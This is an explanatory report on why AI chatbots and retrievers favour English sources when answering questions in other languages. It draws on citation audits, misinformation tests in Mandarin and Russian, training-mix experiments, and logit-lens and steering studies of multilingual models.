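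Asking more questions would make the 60% figure more precise but would not distinguish between these cases. A count of the whole web would not help either, because each company has its own index, obeys restrictions from different publishers and may have indexed few of the pages that answer a particular question. The large differences between Claude and GPT-4o show that the results depend on the system, but these differences could come from the companies' search indexes rather than from how the models treat languages.

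Suzgun and colleagues conclude that distinguishing between the possible causes of the English citations would require access to the companies' internal systems. A company could settle much of the matter by publishing, for a sample of Hindi questions, the searches its chatbot made and all the results they returned, including those the chatbot rejected. People could then judge which results answered each question.

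Outsiders can partly separate a chatbot's bias toward English from a shortage of pages in other languages by looking at pages that exist in both languages. If a government site publishes the same advice in Hindi and English, and a chatbot repeatedly cites the English version in answer to Hindi questions, a shortage of Hindi pages on the web cannot be the reason. The chatbot's index might contain only the English version, but that would also be a bias in the system, at an earlier step.

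### Effects on publishers and readers

A Hindi newspaper can lose credit, and perhaps a visitor, even when a chatbot relies on Indian journalism. The Hindustan Times and India Today cover the country closely, but mainly in English. If a chatbot cites them instead of a Hindi newspaper, the reader may still get a locally informed answer. If it cites English Wikipedia instead, no Indian publisher gets the link.

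None of these audits measured clicks, so the loss in visits is hard to estimate. A Pew study that Chen and Chen cite found that people clicked on a link in 8% of Google searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Most readers never visit the sources, so an extra citation might bring a publisher few visits. But many readers also see only the facts included in the chatbot's answer, so it matters more whose reporting those facts came from.

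Publishers in all languages are losing visitors. Google sent them a third less search traffic worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to figures that Suzgun and colleagues cite, and news executives expect it to fall a further 43% over three years. Blocking AI crawlers protects a publisher's work from unpaid use but also makes a competitor's article more likely to appear in the answer. Both blocking and allowing crawlers are unattractive for a small Hindi outlet that the search engine already has trouble finding.

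The main risk for readers is an answer that looks reasonable and cites a source but is wrong about the place they asked about. One Arabic question in the BBC audit was how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during floods. BBC Arabic reported about 180,000, or 70% of the population. GPT-5 gave a figure of about 50,000 and cited a Ukrainian news agency and the site Maghrebi.org. The lower number may have been an earlier count, but a reader would have had little reason to doubt it.

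Such an error is harder to catch when the source is in English and the reader does not know the language. A chatbot can explain the source in Hindi, but the reader then depends on the same system to check its own answer. In Hindi, 86% of the answers had at least one citation, compared with about 94% in English, French and Turkish.

### When local-language sources are worse

Citing more sources in the user's language would not always make the answers better. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in January 2025 with prompts based on false claims in the news. According to its report, *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), the chatbots failed most often in Russian (55%) and Chinese (51%), followed by Spanish (48%), German and English (both 43%), Italian (39%) and French (34%).

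According to NewsGuard, chatbots repeat whatever is most widely available in a language, credible or not. Where state media dominate and independent outlets are few, they pick up propaganda. A preference for English sources could then protect a Russian speaker from some of it, while a strict preference for Russian sources would expose them to more.

The figures support this less directly than the headline suggests. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts a reply as a failure if it contains a false claim or does not answer the question, so the 55% includes some replies that repeated no propaganda. Chatbots also failed more often in English than in French or Italian, even though English has the most sources. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that they need it.

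A newer NewsGuard test gives better evidence because it also covers the sources. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims favourable to China. When asked the kinds of questions an ordinary user might ask, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, a difference of about 20 answers out of 220 in each language.

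One claim tested was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In English, the French company Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence of this. In Mandarin, it said the claim was true and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Across the test, the chatbots cited Chinese-language sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik nine times in Mandarin and never cited Sputnik in English.

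But ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. The audit used only 20 ordinary questions per chatbot in each language, so a difference of two or three answers could be chance. English sources can carry the same propaganda. Microsoft's Copilot supported the petition claim with an article from AmigoNews.net, an English-language site run by Chinese state media employees, according to a French government agency.

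The chatbots' advantage in English was smaller on topics that English-language outlets probably covered less. For false claims about Western countries, the chatbots failed 25% of the time in Mandarin and 15% in English. For false claims about Taiwan, the rates were 38% and 33%. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets report local Taiwanese news, which leaves more room for Chinese state media. A Taiwanese reader would gain little from a chatbot that switched to English for such a story, and might miss reports by Taiwanese journalists who had checked it.

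The BBC audit contains a similar warning about local-language sources. For Arabic questions, GPT-4o mini often cited the Arabic edition of RT, another Russian state broadcaster. But good reporting exists in languages where state media are strong. For Russian questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited Zerkalo, an independent Belarusian outlet, about three times a day. Favouring English sources over Russian ones would demote Zerkalo along with Sputnik, so reliability is a better criterion than language.

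Searching in several languages can also help English speakers. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield describes looking into conspiracy theories that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found the source and explained it in English.

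## Whether the training imbalance is the cause

The usual explanation for an English bias is that models train on so much English text. According to this explanation, a model trained on more text in a language learns to represent the meaning of passages in that language better. A retriever can then match English passages to questions more easily, and a generator can read and cite them more easily. If this is right, languages with less training text should be at a larger disadvantage, and changing the training mix should change that disadvantage. For example, a model trained mostly on Japanese should favour Japanese documents.

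Other causes could produce the same bias. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may cut a Bengali word into many more pieces than an English one, which makes a Bengali document longer for the model and its words harder to recognise. Languages in the Latin alphabet share many tokens with English, while Russian and Korean share few. In experiments that use machine-translated documents, a poor translation can make a document hard to use. After the main training, developers also fine-tune a model on much smaller sets of example answers, which may be mostly in English.

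Tokenization is only partly a rival explanation, because developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text that may also be mostly English. If tokenization is the cause, the remedy would be a new tokenizer rather than more Bengali text.

### Citation gaps and the amount of text

In the citation experiment by Ki and colleagues, models generally lost more accuracy on documents in languages with less text online. The table shows the accuracy gap for each language, averaged over the six models, and the English bonus, which is the part of the gap that remains after subtracting same-language preference.

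The last column gives each language's share of documents in FineWeb2, the non-English web collection. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss model, lists most of these shares. The Swahili figure comes from *FineWeb2* (2025), which counts about 1.2 million Swahili documents.

| Language | Average gap (points) | English bonus (points) | Share of Common Crawl | Share of FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
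| Spanish | 8.1 | 2.1 | 4.66% | 8.88% |
| French | 8.8 | 2.6 | 4.61% | 7.28% |
| Russian | 9.7 | 3.2 | 6.5% | 13.26% |
| Chinese | 11.1 | 5.5 | 4.99% | 12.66% |
| Korean | 12.4 | 5.4 | 0.84% | 1.27% |
| Arabic | 12.8 | 4.2 | 0.65% | 1.26% |
| Bengali | 18.0 | 6.8 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.31% |
| Swahili | 23.9 | 10.4 | Under 0.1% | 0.03% |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The ordering from most to least text and the ordering from smallest to largest gap have a rank correlation of 0.81, and a random ordering would match at least this well about 1% of the time. For the English bonus alone, the correlation is 0.62, which a random ordering would reach about 6% of the time.

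The gap grows by about 5.4 points with each tenfold fall in a language's share of FineWeb2. If this trend extended to English, which has about nine times as many pages as Spanish in Common Crawl, the gap for English would be roughly 4 points. The actual gap for English is zero by definition, so English does about 4 points better than expected from its amount of text. This advantage could come from the questions being in English, or from the English documents being originals rather than translations.

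Burkert and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation. They had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality correlated with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (0.86). This supports the first step of the causal claim, that models handle a language better when they have seen more of it. But low-resource languages have been catching up with successive model releases, so a language's share of the web does not fully determine how well models handle it.

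### What eight languages cannot settle

The correlation depends on the contrast between four languages with a lot of text and four with little. Within the first group, Russian and Chinese have more text than Spanish and French but also larger gaps, which is the reverse of the overall pattern. Spanish and French share an alphabet and many words with English, which may matter more than a difference of a few percentage points in their share of web text. But Swahili also uses the Latin alphabet and has the largest gap, so script cannot be the main cause.

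Translation quality is harder to rule out. The rank correlation between the automatic quality scores of the eight languages' translated documents and the gaps is 0.60, almost as high as the 0.62 between the amount of text and the English bonus. Bengali has good translations but a large gap, which does not fit this explanation, but one exception among eight languages is weak evidence against it. Translation programs also learn from text, so languages with little of it will tend to have worse translations.

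Languages with more text also tend to get more attention from developers. Burkert and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in their top tier of languages, although Czech (1.15%) and Indonesian (1.10%) have larger shares of Common Crawl, because every major lab gives Korean and Arabic dedicated fine-tuning and testing. Adding Czech and Indonesian to the citation experiment would help separate the effects of text volume and fine-tuning. Their gaps should be smaller than those of Korean and Arabic if the amount of text matters most, and larger if fine-tuning matters most. Researchers would have to allow for the Latin alphabet, which might help Czech and Indonesian.

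The pattern in the averages also does not hold for every model. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the gap is between 0.74 and 0.83 for five of the six models, but only 0.10 for Gemma-3 27B. Gemma's gap was 8.3 points for Bengali and 10.8 for Chinese, which has about 40 times as many documents in FineWeb2. Google may have trained Gemma on a more even mix of languages than the web provides, or later fine-tuning may have made up for the imbalance.

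Models from Chinese developers provide another test, since their training data probably contains a much larger share of Chinese than the web does. Alibaba's two Qwen models still had larger gaps for Chinese than for Spanish (13.4 points to 10.7 for the smaller model and 9.5 to 5.6 for the larger one). The Chinese-tailored model that Sharma and colleagues tested slightly favoured English documents even for Chinese questions. These results count against a simple version of the claim that the training imbalance causes the bias, but neither developer has published how much Chinese its training data contained.

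The retriever BGE-M3, whose training mix is public, did not favour Chinese either, although a fifth of its training pairs were Chinese. For Korean questions, Chinese passages made up a smaller share of its results than of the collection. They may have been less relevant to those questions, but a large share of the training pairs evidently does not guarantee a large share of the results.

In some other experiments, models preferred languages in an order that the amount of text cannot explain. In Östling and Kurfalı's long collections of news articles, models followed Turkish over Russian, although FineWeb2 has about seven times as many Russian documents. Two retrieval models from Voyage favoured Arabic over every language except that of the question, even though Common Crawl has about 60 times as many English pages as Arabic ones.

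Voyage's models are also evidence that later training can change a preference. Sharma and colleagues measured how far above the average document each retriever scored documents in a given language. For Hindi questions, the larger Voyage model scored Arabic documents 1.57 standard deviations above average. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions, which favored English instead of Arabic for German and Chinese questions, scored them 0.89 above average. If both versions had the same original training, the mix of languages in that training cannot explain the difference.

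### Experiments that change the training mix

Languages differ in many ways besides their share of the training data, so correlations across languages are hard to interpret. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel et al., 2024) avoided this problem by training small models on two copies of English. The researchers duplicated the model's vocabulary, so that every token had a twin with a different number, and wrote each training text in one copy or the other. The two copies had the same grammar, content and tokenization, but nothing in the input identified twin tokens as equivalent.

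The researchers trained models with 85 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of books and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better.

| Training text | Perplexity in the first copy | Perplexity in the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% first copy | 21.9 | Not tested |
| 50% of each | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 90% first copy, 10% second copy | 22.5 | 32.8 |

When the two copies made up equal shares of the training text, the model predicted both equally well. When the split was 90/10, it predicted the more common one much better. The copies differed only in how much text the model saw, so the imbalance alone caused the gap. This is the best evidence for the first step of the causal claim, although the models were tiny by current standards.

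Training on the common copy also improved the model's performance on the rare one. A model trained only on the rare copy, 10% of the total text, had a perplexity of 48.4, far worse than the mixed model's 32.8. Each rare-copy token used to train the mixed model was worth about two tokens in a model trained on that copy alone. But when the two copies had equal shares of the training text, the mixed model did slightly worse than two separate models would have.

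This may be because a dominant language leads the model to reuse the same internal components for both languages. Schäfer and colleagues compared the lists of numbers for twin tokens, using a similarity score that is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average score was 0.02 with equal shares and 0.28 with the 90/10 split. More English in the training mix could therefore affect source choice in two opposing ways. It would improve the model's English, but it could also make the model represent other languages more like English, so that a Hindi passage becomes easier to match with an English question.

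The second effect was doubtful in experiments with real English and French. French still gained a little from a 90% English mix, but the gain disappeared with longer training, and the researchers found no sign that the imbalance brought the two languages' representations closer together. The advantage went to whichever language had more text. When French made up 90% of the text, English became the weaker language, with a perplexity of 43.5 instead of 22.5.

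Shared vocabulary also made a difference, even when the training shares stayed the same. In a model trained on 90% English and 10% French, a French token was worth 1.05 tokens in a French-only model when the two languages had separate vocabularies, and 1.27 when identical word pieces counted as the same token. This may be part of why Spanish and French do better than Russian and Chinese in the citation experiment.

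Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, with models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and 30 real languages. They varied the English share from 0% to 100% in two ways. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in other languages. In the other, they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top.

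When the total amount of training text was fixed, the models' predictions in other languages stayed about as good until English reached roughly 40% of the text, and then got worse. When English was added without reducing the text in other languages, the predictions hardly changed, even with 60% English. A large amount of English therefore does little harm by itself, and models do worse in other languages when they have too little text in them. For a language like Swahili, removing English would not help much unless developers could find more Swahili text.

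However, source choice depends on how a model handles English compared with other languages. Performance in English kept improving as its share of the training data rose, even when performance in the other languages stayed the same. The gap between English and Korean can therefore grow without the model's Korean getting worse, and a test of Korean alone would not detect it.

The order in which the models saw the languages had little lasting effect. Runs that used only English for the first quarter of training ended with about the same results in other languages as runs that mixed all the languages from the start. The gains in English came from the extra English tokens.

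### The missing experiment

Both studies measured how well models predict text and answer benchmark questions. Their results support the first step of the causal claim, but neither study gave its models competing documents to choose from, so they do not show whether a different mix of training languages would change which sources a model uses or cites.

A direct test would train several models with different shares of English, say 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, but the same amount of non-English text, the same tokenizer and the same fine-tuning. Each model would receive an English document and an equally useful Korean one. The question would be in French, so that a preference for documents in the question's language could not affect the result. If the preference for the English document rose steadily with the English share, the training mix would be a cause. Another set of models should have Korean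 as the dominant language. If those models favoured Korean documents, the cause would be dominance in training rather than something specific to English.

Models with one to three billion parameters may be too weak to cite reliably, since even the eight-billion-parameter models found the right English document only 60% to 67% of the time. Researchers could instead give the smaller models two contradictory sentences and measure which answer gets the higher probability. Retrievers are also small enough to train repeatedly, and the collection of Emirati laws in Arabic and English would be a good test for them because about half of its documents are in each language.

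### Reading a model's intermediate layers

Another way to examine the causal claim is to look inside a trained model for signs that it relies on English. Each of a model's layers updates a list of numbers for every token, and after the last layer the model turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this last step early. It takes the list after layer *j*, written *h*ⱼ, and calculates which token the model would produce if it stopped there:

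P(*t* | *h*ⱼ) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*ⱼ) / Σₛ exp(*u*ₛ · *h*ⱼ)

Here *u*ₜ is the list of numbers that the model uses to score token *t* as an output, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Repeating the calculation at each layer gives a series of words that shows roughly how the prediction develops.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, and the model had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur". The final layer gave the Chinese word for flower, but some earlier layers gave the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

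Across 139 Chinese words and three sizes of the model, the first half of the layers usually produced neither the right Chinese word nor its English equivalent. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle layers, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. French, German and Russian gave similar results. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, however, the two probabilities rose together.

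*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended this to whole sentences. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its layers before it produced the French ones. This did not happen with small grammatical words such as "du" and "le". The researchers had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked how often the English equivalent of a word appeared inside the model. The table gives the results for Mandarin, where no word is spelled the same as in English.

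| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The models with more training languages relied less on English. But the comparison covers only four models, and Aya was the only one with Mandarin among its main languages. Mixtral used English more often than Llama for French and German, which both were trained on. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models might use English more, but Aya is half the size of Llama and used English least.

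Models trained on more Japanese provide a better test of whether the training mix is responsible. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama with Swallow, a Llama model trained further on Japanese text, and with LLM-jp, a model trained on both languages from the start. In Japanese tasks, Llama's middle layers produced English words. Swallow's middle layers also gave Japanese words a noticeable probability, and LLM-jp's produced almost no English when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in blanks.

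A model's internal language therefore depends at least partly on its training mix, and further training can change it. Researchers could run an inexpensive version of the missing experiment by giving Llama and Swallow matching English and Japanese documents and checking whether Swallow's additional Japanese training text also changed which document it used.

### English or a shared space

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the English words in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts in a space that is partly separate from the words of any language but closer to English than to other languages. They do not think the model translates a question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. Schut and colleagues give English a larger role, arguing that models make their main decisions about meaning in a space centred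 on English.

The logit lens cannot settle this, because it can describe a concept only with tokens from the model's vocabulary. If a middle layer represents the concept of a flower independently of any language, the lens will still return the closest word for flower, which may be the English one because the model has seen it most often. Some Chinese words also have no single token in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the lens cannot return them as whole words.

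Schut and colleagues have stronger evidence from steering, which changes what a model does instead of only examining its internal numbers. A researcher subtracts the numbers for one word from those for another, such as "hate" from "love", and adds the difference to the model's internal numbers while it is writing, which tends to move the output towards love. Differences calculated from English text generally worked better than those calculated from French text for making a model write a French sentence about a given topic.

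English had an advantage, which it should not have had if the space were equally close to every language. But English text might also give a cleaner measurement of the same shared concept, since the model represents English best. The steering differences for the same concept were quite similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers, which is hard to explain if each language has its own space. The evidence best fits a largely shared space, closer to the language that dominated training.

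### From internal English to the choice of sources

A model that represents everything in a space close to English does not necessarily favor English documents. If it converts a Korean report and its English translation into nearly the same internal numbers, it should be about equally likely to use either. The English report gains an advantage only if the Korean one loses something in the conversion, or if the model also encodes the original language and this affects which report it uses. A shared space could even reduce bias by allowing a Korean passage to match an English question.

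Ki and colleagues used the logit lens to trace how models arrived at a document number. They found no sign, in Llama-3.1 8B or in larger models, that a model first selected an English document and then switched to the correct one. In Llama-3.3 70B, correct and incorrect numbers both began to appear around layer 40 of 80, and correct ones were always more common. Qwen-3 14B produced hardly any valid numbers before its last three layers.

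This does not contradict the studies that found English words inside models. A document number is the same in English and Korean, so the lens cannot show which language the model used to represent the document. Ki and colleagues also note that the method cannot locate precisely where a model makes a decision. To test whether the language of the representation affects citation, an experiment would have to change it, for example by steering it from Korean towards English, and check whether the model then cited the document more often.

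Using a different internal language does not always affect a model's performance either. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) measured how consistently models used one internal language when researchers disrupted their tasks. For the Japanese model LLM-jp-3, lower consistency was correlated with worse results in some settings, but in one English-to-Japanese setting the correlation was almost zero (0.02).

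Different training mixes could explain why GPT-5.2 favoured English sentences in Östling and Kurfalı's tests while GPT-5-nano favoured those in other languages, but so could differences in model size or fine-tuning.

### Facts recalled without a search

English training text can also influence an answer when the model is given no English documents. If a model stores a fact in a form that all its languages share, it can learn the fact from English pages and use it to answer a Hindi question. Schut and colleagues tested for shared storage with English, German, Dutch and French questions about capital cities. They damaged the model's internal numbers until it could no longer answer, then restored them piece by piece to find where the fact was stored. The layers important for recalling the fact were similar in all four languages.

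They also blended the internal numbers for the same question in two languages, such as Dutch and English:

*h* = *α* · *h*(Dutch) + (1 − *α*) · *h*(English)

Changing *α* from 0 to 1 moves the blend from English to Dutch. The models were generally about as accurate on these blends as in the two original languages, so a blend of the Dutch and English questions about Canada's capital can still produce the answer "Ottawa". This suggests that the models represent the fact and the language at least partly separately. The models also tended to answer such blends in English.

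Questions about capital cities cannot show which language a model learned a fact from, because pages in every language give the same answer. A better test would use facts on which Hindi and English sources disagree, such as the share of the world's merchant mariners who are Indian. Researchers could collect many such facts, switch off search and ask about each one in both languages. If models gave the figure from English sources even when asked in Hindi, they would be relying on those sources in a way that no audit of citations could detect. GPT-5's answer to the mariners question matched English sources, but its citation alone cannot show whether the answer came from the Indian site it cited or from its training.
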